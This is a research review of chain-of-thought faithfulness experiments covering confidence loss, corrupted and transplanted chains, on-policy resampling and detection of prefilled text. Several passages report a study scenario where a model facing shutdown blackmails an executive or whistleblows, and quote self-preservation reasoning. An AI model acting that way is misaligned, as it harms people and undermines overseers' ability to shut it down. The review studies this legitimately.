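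### Confidence and the reasoning horizon

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this change. They first calculate the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer:

**Margin = (score of the correct answer − score of the best alternative) / typical spread of the model's scores**

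The spread puts models with different scoring ranges on a common scale. They then compare the margins from the original and edited chains:

**Loss of confidence = 100 × (original margin − edited margin) / |original margin|**

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75 and the model still ranks the correct answer first. If it falls to −1, the loss is 125 and the model now ranks another answer above the correct one. A negative loss means the edit made the model more confident in the correct answer.

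Ye and colleagues changed one step at a time, cut the chain there and measured the margin for the answer. They used 100 examples each from GSM8K, PrOntoQA (logic questions) and Dyck-n (bracket matching). They define the *reasoning horizon* as the position, excluding the first step, where an edit caused the greatest average loss. They argue that steps after this point contribute little to the answer or interfere with it.

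| Model | Loss, GSM8K | Loss, PrOntoQA | Horizon, GSM8K (8 steps) | Horizon, Dyck-n (12 steps) | Horizon, PrOntoQA (16 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues describe a consistent horizon at 70% to 85% of the chain, but the positions in their table range from 63% to 100%. For two of the three models, the PrOntoQA horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be unimportant. Any set of scores has a highest point, so finding one doesn't show that the model stops using its reasoning there. And because they cut the chain at the edit, a small loss at a late step may only mean that the earlier steps already contained enough to answer the question.

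Gemma's negative score on PrOntoQA can also be interpreted in more than one way. Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that the reasoning justified the answer after the fact, since accuracy was 99%. But the edit changed the model's confidence, so the text had some influence. Their sample edit replaces "Every" with "No", which could push a model towards "False" on questions where that is the right answer.

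The late horizon seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that early errors do more harm. In their experiments, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when the edit came a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. But their models wrote the remaining steps before answering, so they could either correct the error or build on it. After an early edit, more steps can build on the error and fewer correct ones remain to contradict it. When the model answers straight after the edit, a late error may matter more because it affects the value that the model needs next.

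The two studies also tested the same model, Gemma-2-9B, on GSM8K, and their results seem to conflict. Jia and Mu found that only 3.9% of errors reached the final answer, while Ye and colleagues found an average confidence loss of 61.5. The questions and edits were not identical, and cutting the chain may account for some of the loss. The results can both be true if the edited step made Gemma less sure of the right answer without changing which answer it preferred, or if the extra steps in Jia and Mu's test let it recover. A model can therefore silently bypass an error in its final answer even when the error substantially affects its confidence.

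## How models respond to another model's reasoning

When the writer and the reader get only the question and the same edited chain, any systematic difference between their answers must come from how the two models use that text. Unedited chains provide a baseline for how far the reader follows another model's reasoning.

### Agreement between readers of the same chain

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) swapped intact chains of thought among five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some chains came from one model, and several models had built others together, sentence by sentence. The researchers had another model remove any stated answer from each chain, then placed the chain in the part of the receiving model's turn reserved for reasoning. On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where a model calculates a clinical value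 from a note about a patient, agreement between pairs of models rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66% when they shared a chain. On a second set of questions, where models infer an instruction from five examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Agreement between models is more informative than accuracy here. If a chain leads to a wrong value and all five models give that value, the text has determined every answer, but accuracy is zero. If the chain is right, a model may have reached the correct answer without relying on it. Models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer independently, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways and separate mistakes seldom give the same number. This can still happen, for instance when two models use the same incorrect formula, so the comparison with the baseline matters. Pal and colleagues found that shared chains also led models to agree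 on wrong answers, even when the chain didn't mention the answer.

Training a model can make readers of its reasoning agree more without making them more accurate. In one experiment, they trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical questions and gave its reasoning chains to the five readers before and after training. Agreement among the readers rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy went from 30% to 29%.

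The accuracy figures still help show when a chain overrides the reader's own ability. The table gives accuracy on MedCalc-Bench for every pair.

| Source of the chain | Nemotron-1.5B reads | OpenThinker-7B reads | GPT-OSS-20B reads | QwQ-32B reads | DAPO-32B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
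| GPT-OSS-20B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| DAPO-32B | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

GPT-OSS did about as well without a chain of thought as with its own, so its own chain seems to have added little. Yet its accuracy fell from 45% to 24% when it read the smallest model's chains, so a model can follow bad reasoning even when it doesn't need a chain to answer.

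Reading the same chains also made the readers' accuracy more similar. Without a chain, their accuracy ranged from 10% to 45%, but with OpenThinker's chains all five scored between 21% and 26%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when weaker readers received complete chains from stronger writers. On each of their three question sets, the readers' accuracy came to within 4 percentage points of the writer's, on average.

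### Chains with an inserted error

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) tested readers on both intact and corrupted chains in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, a revised version of their paper on thinkers and executors. Four models wrote the chains and seven others read them, which gave 28 pairs. Each writer also corrupted its own chains, following a prompt to add a subtle but fatal error, keep the length and tone, and leave out the final answer.

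Three measures summarise the results. *Verifiability* is the share of all questions on which the reader reaches the writer's answer when given the intact chain. *Correctability* is the share of the reader's unaided mistakes that an intact chain corrects. *Deceptiveness* is the share of the reader's unaided correct answers that become wrong when it reads a corrupted chain.

| Question set | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
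|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

Deceptiveness differs from net sensitivity in that it compares the reader's answer with the one the reader gave from the question alone, and it has no placebo. The lack of a placebo matters little on GSM8K, where readers given an intact chain departed from the writer's answer only 3.4% of the time, so most of the 49.2% loss must come from the corruption. On CommonsenseQA, readers given an intact chain departed from the writer's answer 19.5% of the time, so some of the 29.9% loss may come from adding any chain at all.

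The prompt probably raised all three figures, because its wording was "Using the logic provided, what is the final answer?" A reader that follows a bad chain may just be doing what the user asked. The writers' prompt also required each original chain to end with the answer. If that line was included in what the readers received, some of the agreement on intact chains could come from copying.

Readers differed widely in how many correct answers they lost.

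| Reader | GSM8K: solved unaided (of 833) | GSM8K: correct answers lost | ARC: solved unaided (of 757) | ARC: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 40 | 54% | 524 | 26% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41 | 51% | 589 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 60% | 581 | 33% |
| Falcon3-10B | 145 | 61% | 676 | 34% |
| Gemma3-12B | 162 | 63% | 50 | 18% |
| Phi4-14B | 456 | 27% | 735 | 16% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 304 | 36% | 726 | 36% |

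Llama3.1-70B is five times the size of Phi4-14B but lost more of its correct answers on all four question sets. Phi4-14B's average loss was low, but Aggarwal and colleagues describe it as "fully susceptible" to reasoning chains from Phi4-Reasoning, a model from the same family.

The percentages are also calculated from different questions for each reader. Gemma2-2B could go from right to wrong only on the 40 GSM8K questions it had answered correctly alone, which were probably among the easiest. Gemma3-12B's result on ARC is also doubtful, because the scoring program probably failed to read many of its answers. The model solved only 50 of 757 four-option questions unaided, when guessing would give about 189.

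Results depended even more on which model wrote the reasoning than on which model read it. On GSM8K, deceptiveness differed by more than 60 points between writers and by about 35 between readers. The exact difference between writers is uncertain because the published averages for each writer do not match the overall average. Much of the difference between writers reflects how well each one corrupted the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 often declined and returned a correct chain, which made its text look harmless, while Phi4-Reasoning produced the most misleading chains on every set. When two people and a language model checked 1,000 corrupted chains, they agreed on 925 and judged 24.5% of those incoherent.

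If a model refuses to insert errors into its own reasoning, the models that read it receive no inserted errors, and an editing test will make it look as though they ignored them. This is a reason to have a program or a third model make the edits, and to check each edit before using it.

### Chains written for a different question

In an earlier study, *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) obtained misleading chains by having GPT-4 alter a question and write a chain for the altered version, rather than editing an existing chain. For example, GPT-4 changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, who is a god of the sea like Poseidon. The new chain explains that Poseidon and Neptune share similar roles, so it points to the wrong answer when placed after the original question about Vulcan.

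They measured the effect as a loss of accuracy:

**Indirect effect = accuracy with the original chain − accuracy with the chain for the altered question**

GPT-4 and ChatGPT each answered from their own reasoning chains. In a separate analysis, 12 reader set-ups, one of them ChatGPT, answered from GPT-4's chains. The table shows the loss of accuracy for some of these, in percentage points.

| Model answering | Source of the chains | StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | GSM8K | Causal understanding |
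|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 57.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | 26.1 | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 1.4 | −2.3 |

Whether the writer or the reader of a chain loses more accuracy can depend on the choice of questions. On GSM8K, ChatGPT and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost nearly three times as much accuracy when given GPT-4's chains as GPT-4 itself did. On the other two question sets, all 12 reader set-ups lost less accuracy than GPT-4. A researcher who saw only the GSM8K results might therefore conclude that GPT-4 relied less on its chains than other models did.

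Paul and colleagues explain the mathematics result by noting that GPT-4 often treated the misleading steps as incorrect and went on to write correct ones. A chain for an altered mathematics problem may contain numbers that conflict with the original question, so a capable model can easily tell that something is wrong.

The two Llama-2 rows suggest that training affects how closely a reader follows a chain. The chat version, which had further training with human feedback, lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K, while the version without it lost 27.5 points.

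These figures come close to a writer-reader comparison but don't provide one. Paul and colleagues did not design the two analyses so that one result could be subtracted from the other, and neither analysis includes a placebo. A loss of accuracy also differs from the share of answers that change, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another. The paper's introduction states that GPT-4 changes its answer only 30% of the time, but this figure matches the average of GPT-4's three accuracy losses.

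### Distracting and guiding passages

A reader may also have to cope with text that has nothing to do with the question. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether 15 open models could return to a problem after such a passage. They took 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. For each problem they:

1. kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the model's own chain;
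2. added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a chain that the same model had written for another question;
3. let the model continue reasoning and checked its final answer.

*Recoverability* is the share of these runs that still end in the correct answer. In the main test, the model wrote all of the reasoning itself, but part of it was for a different problem. In another test, Li and Goyal took the distracting passages from five other models. In a separate test, they kept the first paragraph of the original chain, which usually restates the question.

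| Model | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks | Recovered, own distracting text | Recovered, other models' distracting text | Recovered, own distracting text after the original opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 68.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 25.2% | 56.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
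| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 83.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 57.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 67.4% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 86.2% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark score of the 15 models but the second-worst recoverability, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time. Across all 15, the rank correlation between benchmark score and recoverability is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Problem difficulty can't explain the failures, because every model reliably solved these problems without the distraction.

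A distraction did the most damage at the start of the chain. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the distraction came first and 90.5% when it came after 60% of the chain. Keeping the original opening paragraph raised the average for all 15 models by more than 11 points, even though that paragraph rarely contains any of the solution. Transplanting only the middle of a chain could therefore make the model reading it look more suggestible than it is, so both models should get the chain from its beginning.

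Training seems to account for some of the differences between models. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct chains from three different teacher models. Those trained on chains from AM-Thinking-32B became worse than the others at recovering from damaged chains, although their benchmark scores were similar. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised their recoverability by 15.3 to 28.9 points.

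The second main test reverses the first and does use text from other models. It measures *guidability*, the share of problems that a model solves after reading the first part of a correct chain of reasoning by a stronger model. Li and Goyal chose problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and supplied between 20% and 80% of a chain by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. They tested the ten models that had enough such problems. On the problems that were too hard for all ten, the highest guidability was 9.2%.

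When each model instead had its own set of hard problems, the scores reached 35.0%. But on average 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer, so part of this success may have come from copying. The models also sometimes rejected a correct answer in the passage and switched to a wrong approach.

The models seem to have lacked the ability to finish the harder problems. Unfamiliar text was probably not the main obstacle, since on problems they could always solve alone, they still succeeded at least 98.1% of the time after reading another model's guidance. The lack of ability also helps reconcile this result with that of Cheng and colleagues, whose readers often succeeded from partial chains but could already solve some of the problems unaided.

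In an editing test, a reader that can't finish the problem may give unstable answers whatever the text contains. Its answers could then change about as often after the placebo as after the material edit, so net sensitivity would be near zero for reasons unrelated to whether it follows the chain.

### What this means for choosing a reader

Matching a reader to the writer on accuracy is still sensible, but it leaves a large source of variation uncontrolled. In Aggarwal and colleagues' GSM8K results, Phi4-14B lost 27% of its correct answers when given corrupted chains from four writers, while Gemma3-12B lost 63% when given corrupted chains from the same four. Ignoring placebos and the different questions behind each percentage, if a writer lost 45% on the same test, the reader's loss minus the writer's would be −18 points with Phi4-14B as the reader and +18 with Gemma3-12B, even though the writer's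 behaviour would be identical in both cases.

One remedy is to take chains from a third model, edit them in the same way and give them to both the writer and the reader. This measures how readily each model follows text that neither wrote. If the reader's net sensitivity is 30 points higher than the writer's on these chains, the same gap on the writer's chains is no evidence that the writer treats its own reasoning differently.

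This preliminary test should use the same kind of edits as the main test. Li and Goyal's scores measure whether a model abandons one problem for another, and a model that resists this well may still accept 46 as the product of 3 and 12. Using several reader models and reporting each one's result also helps, since an average could hide differences as large as the one between Phi4-14B and Gemma3-12B.

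### Evidence from separate experiments

No published study appears to have given the same edited chains to both the model that wrote them and a different model under the same conditions. Pal and colleagues tested writers and readers together, but left the reasoning in the chains intact. Aggarwal and colleagues corrupted the chains, but did not test any writer on its own chains. Lu and colleagues compared readers from the writer's model family with readers from another family, but they used unedited chains, both correct and incorrect, and had only models other than the writer continue them.

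Several of these experiments allow a narrower comparison of how a model responds to its own text and to text by others. In Pal and colleagues' table, models were right 32.0% of the time with their own chains and 32.6% with one another's. Both averages weight every model equally as a writer and as a reader, so differences in ability largely cancel out. In Li and Goyal's experiment, changing the source of the distracting text moved the average by only half a point. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line about as often in its own chains as in prewritten ones. These results fit Napa and colleagues' finding that models detect edits to their own chains about as well as edits to others'.

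On balance, the evidence suggests that a model treats its own text much like another model's, but none of the experiments tested this with a material edit and a matching placebo. ChatGPT is an exception: in Paul and colleagues' results, misleading chains it had written lowered its accuracy more than GPT-4's did, by 12.7 points on StrategyQA and 16.5 points on causal understanding. The two models' chains may have differed in how misleading they were, so authorship may not be the cause.

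It would be a mistake to estimate the difference between how errors affect a chain's writer and its readers by subtracting figures from different studies. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, an error in Gemma-2-9B's own chain reached the final answer in 3.9% of GSM8K cases. Aggarwal and colleagues' readers lost between 27% and 63% of their correct GSM8K answers to corrupted chains. However, Gemma continued from a single changed number or operator and had room to correct it, while the readers got a whole rewritten chain and an instruction to use it. The studies also used different models and selected their questions differently. Any of these differences could have produced much of the 23 to 59 point gap between the results.

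## Reasoning text a model would not have written

When the writer and the reader are given the same edited chain, the writer has produced most of the text, while the reader might have used other words, other steps or another method. *Thought Branches* calls an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, given the reasoning before it, and *off-policy* if the model probably would not have. Most sentences that a researcher types in are off-policy. The same terms can describe the unedited steps.

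| Part of the chain | For the writer | For the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left as the writer wrote them | On-policy | Off-policy to some degree |
| An error that a researcher or a program puts in | Usually off-policy | Usually off-policy |
| An error that the writer makes when it writes the step again | On-policy | Often off-policy |

Almost any model could write "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36", so on the egg question, either model could have written the reasoning that comes before the edit. A chain of several thousand words on a competition problem contains much more that the model reading it would have written differently. Even a model's own text can be off-policy, as when *Thought Branches* moves reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one.

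A researcher can measure unfamiliarity as *surprisal*, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to a token before seeing it. If a model assigns 99% to 36 and 0.01% to 46, their surprisals are 0.01 and 9.2. The average surprisal of the unedited tokens shows how unfamiliar the chain is to each model, and the surprisal of the edited tokens shows how much the edit stands out.

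### How familiarity could change the gap

Models tend to be more certain about what comes next when they are reading their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this certainty as entropy:

***H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all possible next tokens**

Entropy is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one next token and 0.69 when it splits it evenly between two. Five chat models each answered the same 20 prompts, then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held for all five, the cause can't be that one model writes more predictable text than the rest.

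The difference was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with about 70 billion. The paper's abstract says entropy is three to four times lower on-policy across size classes, which doesn't fit the smallest models. The difference was also absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the first stage of that training produced the effect only for text in the assistant's turn, and later stages extended it to text in the user's message. Moving a chain out of the model's own turn may therefore reduce the writer's advantage without removing it.

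These texts were ordinary replies, and lower entropy doesn't by itself make an answer harder to change, but it could widen the writer-reader gap. Suppose the writer's score for $62 is 4 points higher than its score for $82, while the reader's is only 2 points higher because the reader is less certain in unfamiliar text. An edit that shifts this difference by 3 points towards $82 in both models changes only the reader's answer. The gap is then positive even though the edit had the same effect on both models' scores.

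Familiarity could also narrow the gap. The tokens before the edit are predictable to the writer, while many of them are surprising to the reader. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy rises after a token that is more surprising than the model expected, and that the proportional rise depends on how large the excess is relative to the entropy just before the token. The same wrong number should therefore cause a larger proportional rise in the writer. That might make the writer less likely to keep its original answer, although it might also lead the writer to check the number. The reader might ignore the unfamiliar reasoning and solve the problem from the question, in which case the edit would hardly affect its answer.

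Existing results don't settle which effect is larger. In Li and Goyal's main distraction test, recovery ranged from 29% to 98% across models, so responses to off-policy text can differ widely. But the test did not compare familiar with unfamiliar reasoning, because each model had written its own distracting passages for a different problem.

Subtracting the placebo rate removes the effect of unfamiliarity only if the placebo is as surprising as the error. Replacing 36 with "thirty-six" may be only mildly unusual, while the model would almost never write 46. An odd but correct wording, such as "40 − 4", may match the error more closely. Comparing the surprisal of the two edits shows whether it does.

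### Inserting sentences into a decision

*Thought Branches* tested whether off-policy edits have less influence than on-policy ones. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him. A related test covered whistleblowing, where the model reports the misconduct to someone else.

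The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such behaviour, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took some from other models' chains or from the same model's other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They used the five most influential positions in each chain and got similar results with random positions.

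The three kinds of off-policy sentence barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rates by up to 100% for some meanings.

The immediate effects differed less. A language model compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and judged whether the reasoning changed direction, acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan, or continued without acknowledging it. The table omits the second category, which makes up the rest of each total.

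| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
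| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than off-policy sentences did. This gap is too small to explain the much larger difference in final decisions, so many of the plan changes after off-policy sentences must have been temporary or have led to the same decision.

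In the blackmail scenario, sentences from the same model's other chains changed the plan slightly less often than sentences from other models. In the whistleblowing scenario, they changed it more often than sentences from other models, but still less often than resampled sentences. A sentence may have more effect if the same model wrote it, but how well it fits the surrounding reasoning seems to matter more. This is somewhat reassuring for transplants, which give a model a coherent chain from another model rather than a stray sentence.

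Some of the advantage of resampling could also come from content, because the resampled sentences may have been more informative. One off-policy insertion, "But I'm not sure", followed a remark about who could carry out the shutdown, and the model went on to process its emails. One resampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", rejected the idea just before it, and the model switched to writing to the board. Both insertions express doubt, but the second gives the model a reason to drop a plan.

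The pattern did not hold in mathematics, where resampled sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect and handwritten ones the least likely. But resampled sentences also had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. *Thought Branches* suggests that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes of strategy do.

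That matters for the egg question and others like it, because a handwritten error in a calculation may be harder to ignore than a handwritten doubt about blackmail. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* supports this. It found that the continuation reused more of the inserted words when the error reached the final answer than when the model bypassed it.

### Resampling an error

To create an on-policy error in the egg chain, the researcher would follow these steps:

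1. Cut the writer's chain just before "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36."
2. Have the writer produce many candidates for the next sentence.
3. Keep the candidates that give a wrong total, such as 46.
4. Run the model many times from each of these sentences, and the same number of times from the original one.
5. Compare how often each answer occurs.

*Thought Branches* used 100 runs per sentence in its main analysis. It selected candidates by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, which works for a category like doubt. For arithmetic, a program should check the number instead, since "make 36" and "make 46" would probably count as nearly the same sentence by that comparison.

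Models can respond very differently to errors a model made on its own than to inserted errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to announce and correct inserted errors in four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. They then gave each model errors made by a version of itself trained only on correct solutions.

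| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Naturally occurring errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

For multiplication, the program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors when given 10,000 attempts at each, so the natural errors were not of an unusual type. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since a model makes its own mistakes in contexts that make them plausible. Another possible explanation is that a model that can't do a step correctly can't check it either. Under either explanation, a model's recovery from an inserted error is weak evidence of how it would treat its own mistake. The models tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and special training, so the difference may not be the same size in other models.

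The more capable the model, the more samples it takes to find errors by resampling. If the writer gets 3 × 12 wrong once in 10,000 attempts, collecting 50 errors takes about 500,000 candidates, not counting the runs that measure the errors' effect. On easy questions, this may be impossible in practice. The errors found this way will come mostly from hard questions and hard steps, so they won't represent the question set as a whole.

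*Thought Branches* also had an AI agent write sentences while it could see the probabilities that the model gave to each token, but these sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. Candidate sentences also need to be chosen carefully. A filter that only looks for the wrong total, 46, would accept "that makes 46, or rather 36", even though the sentence goes on to retract that total.

In a writer-reader test, resampling the error from the writer also creates an imbalance. An error typed in by hand is usually off-policy for both models, but a resampled one is on-policy only for the writer. If on-policy errors have more influence, the writer's net sensitivity will rise while the reader's may not, and the gap between reader and writer will shrink. If the gap is still positive with resampled errors, it is harder to attribute to an unnatural edit.

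A fairer design has both models write candidate errors from the same cut, then tests each model on both sets. If each model follows its own errors more than the other's, then familiarity with the edit matters. The writer still wrote the steps before the cut, so this design controls only for who wrote the edit.

### When a deleted step comes back

Deleting a step raises a different problem, because a model that continues reasoning may write it again. If a researcher removes "5 break, so 31 are left", the model may state two sentences later that 31 eggs remain. The final answer then stays the same, but the chain still contains the step.

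*Thought Branches* measures this tendency as *resilience*. The procedure cuts the chain at the chosen sentence, has the model continue, and searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, it cuts the chain there and repeats. Resilience is the number of times the content comes back before a continuation leaves it out. If 31 appears in the first two continuations but not the third, its resilience is 2.

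The researchers then measured the effect of a sentence using only the runs in which its content never reappeared. They compared the mix of responses in those runs with the mix when the sentence was present, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of replacement and had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. When the researchers replaced each sentence only once, its content could return, which hid this difference and made all the categories look about equally important.

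Runs selected in this way may differ in more than the missing step. A run on the egg question that never mentions 31 has probably used an unusual method or made a mistake, either of which could change its answer. Researchers must also choose a cut-off for a close match, and *Thought Branches* sets it at the median similarity.

Even so, resilience is useful in a writer-reader test that lets the models continue the reasoning. The writer may be more likely than the reader to restore a step, because the writer originally chose it. If only the writer restores the step, the writer will look less dependent on it. Counting how often each model restores the step would show whether this happens.

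### Whether models notice the change

A model might also treat edited text differently because it recognises that someone has altered it. Napa and colleagues tested four open models, which detected edits no better than chance without a warning and only modestly better with one, whether the reasoning was their own or another model's.

Those edits were deletions, paraphrases, irrelevant steps and whole chains written by other models, and none was a wrong calculation. The models located a paraphrase or deletion in only a few per cent of cases, far less often than they located an irrelevant step. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy in deciding whether a chain had changed fell well below chance. A believable numerical error is probably more like this kind of step than an irrelevant one.

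In other experiments, models showed more awareness of text they had not written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave eight models passages that argued for one side of a trivial choice, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only choices on which the model had given the same answer to seven wordings of the question. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was writing it. The table compares these studies with those by Napa and colleagues and by Asvin G. and Lindsey.

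| Study | Altered text | Question to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napa and colleagues | Reasoning about exam and competition questions | Did someone modify the chain? | Mostly a little above chance, after a warning |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning or replies that argue against the model's usual choice | Did someone insert any of your earlier text? | Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35%, with no false alarms; four of the eight models detected almost none |
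| Asvin G. and Lindsey | The first words of a reply on a topic the model could choose | Did someone write the start of your answer? | Llama-3.1-70B gave the right verdict a probability of 56% to 99% on five topics |
| Cetoli | Every "the" in a short factual answer | None | 19 models remarked on an odd word in 1% to 46% of replies |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never reported an insertion, which fits the weak results for open models in Napa and colleagues' study. The high scores came mainly from Anthropic's Claude models.

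The format of the text matters too. Claude's interface didn't allow prefilling the actual reasoning section, so Wang and colleagues placed the reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 cited structural oddities like this tag in 97% of its explanations for flagging such a passage. The score for inserted reasoning may therefore mostly reflect the format, and the model might not have flagged a prefill in the actual reasoning section.

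When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food, it had usually settled on one before it wrote anything, so starting its answer with "Haggis is" conflicted with that choice. An edited egg chain does not change the subject in this way. They also chose the five topics because short openings reliably triggered detection there, so 56% to 99% is not a typical detection rate.

Cetoli's edits were the most conspicuous, with a word like "scarf" appearing repeatedly in a factual answer. Even so, fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. Some others remarked on the strange word but attributed it to a typo or the user's question, and one said it was a joke.

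How well models detect altered reasoning also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used reasoning that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual choice, the model's balanced accuracy was 72% when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason first. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing gives 50%.) When the researchers altered ordinary conversations and asked models to continue them, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change.

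### Reacting without reporting

Altered text can affect a model even when the model rarely mentions the edits. In Cetoli's experiment, average surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on an odd word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 and did so in 46%. The increase doesn't show that a model recognised its own text, since a sentence full of misplaced words is hard for any model to continue.

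Wang and colleagues measured separately whether a model resisted an inserted passage and whether it reported the insertion. They counted a model as resisting if it returned to its usual choice despite the passage. Across models and conditions, the correlation between resisting and reporting was only 0.08. With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without reporting the insertion in 25% of cases, and in another 11% it reported the insertion but did not resist.

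Reporting an inserted passage and resisting it depended mainly on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the passage led to 4.7 times higher odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would report it, but had no clear effect on whether it resisted. When the passage argued against the model's usual choice rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, but the odds of a report were only 1.7 times as high. All eight models resisted more when the passage opposed their choice, including the four that almost never reported an insertion.

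For a writer-reader test, this suggests that an unfamiliar style may affect a model's reports more than its answers, while the content of an edit may affect its answers more than its reports. The evidence is only suggestive because it concerns preferences between games, which have no right answer, unlike calculations. Style can also affect reasoning in other ways. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* found that paraphrasing a chain of thought reduced later expressions of doubt.

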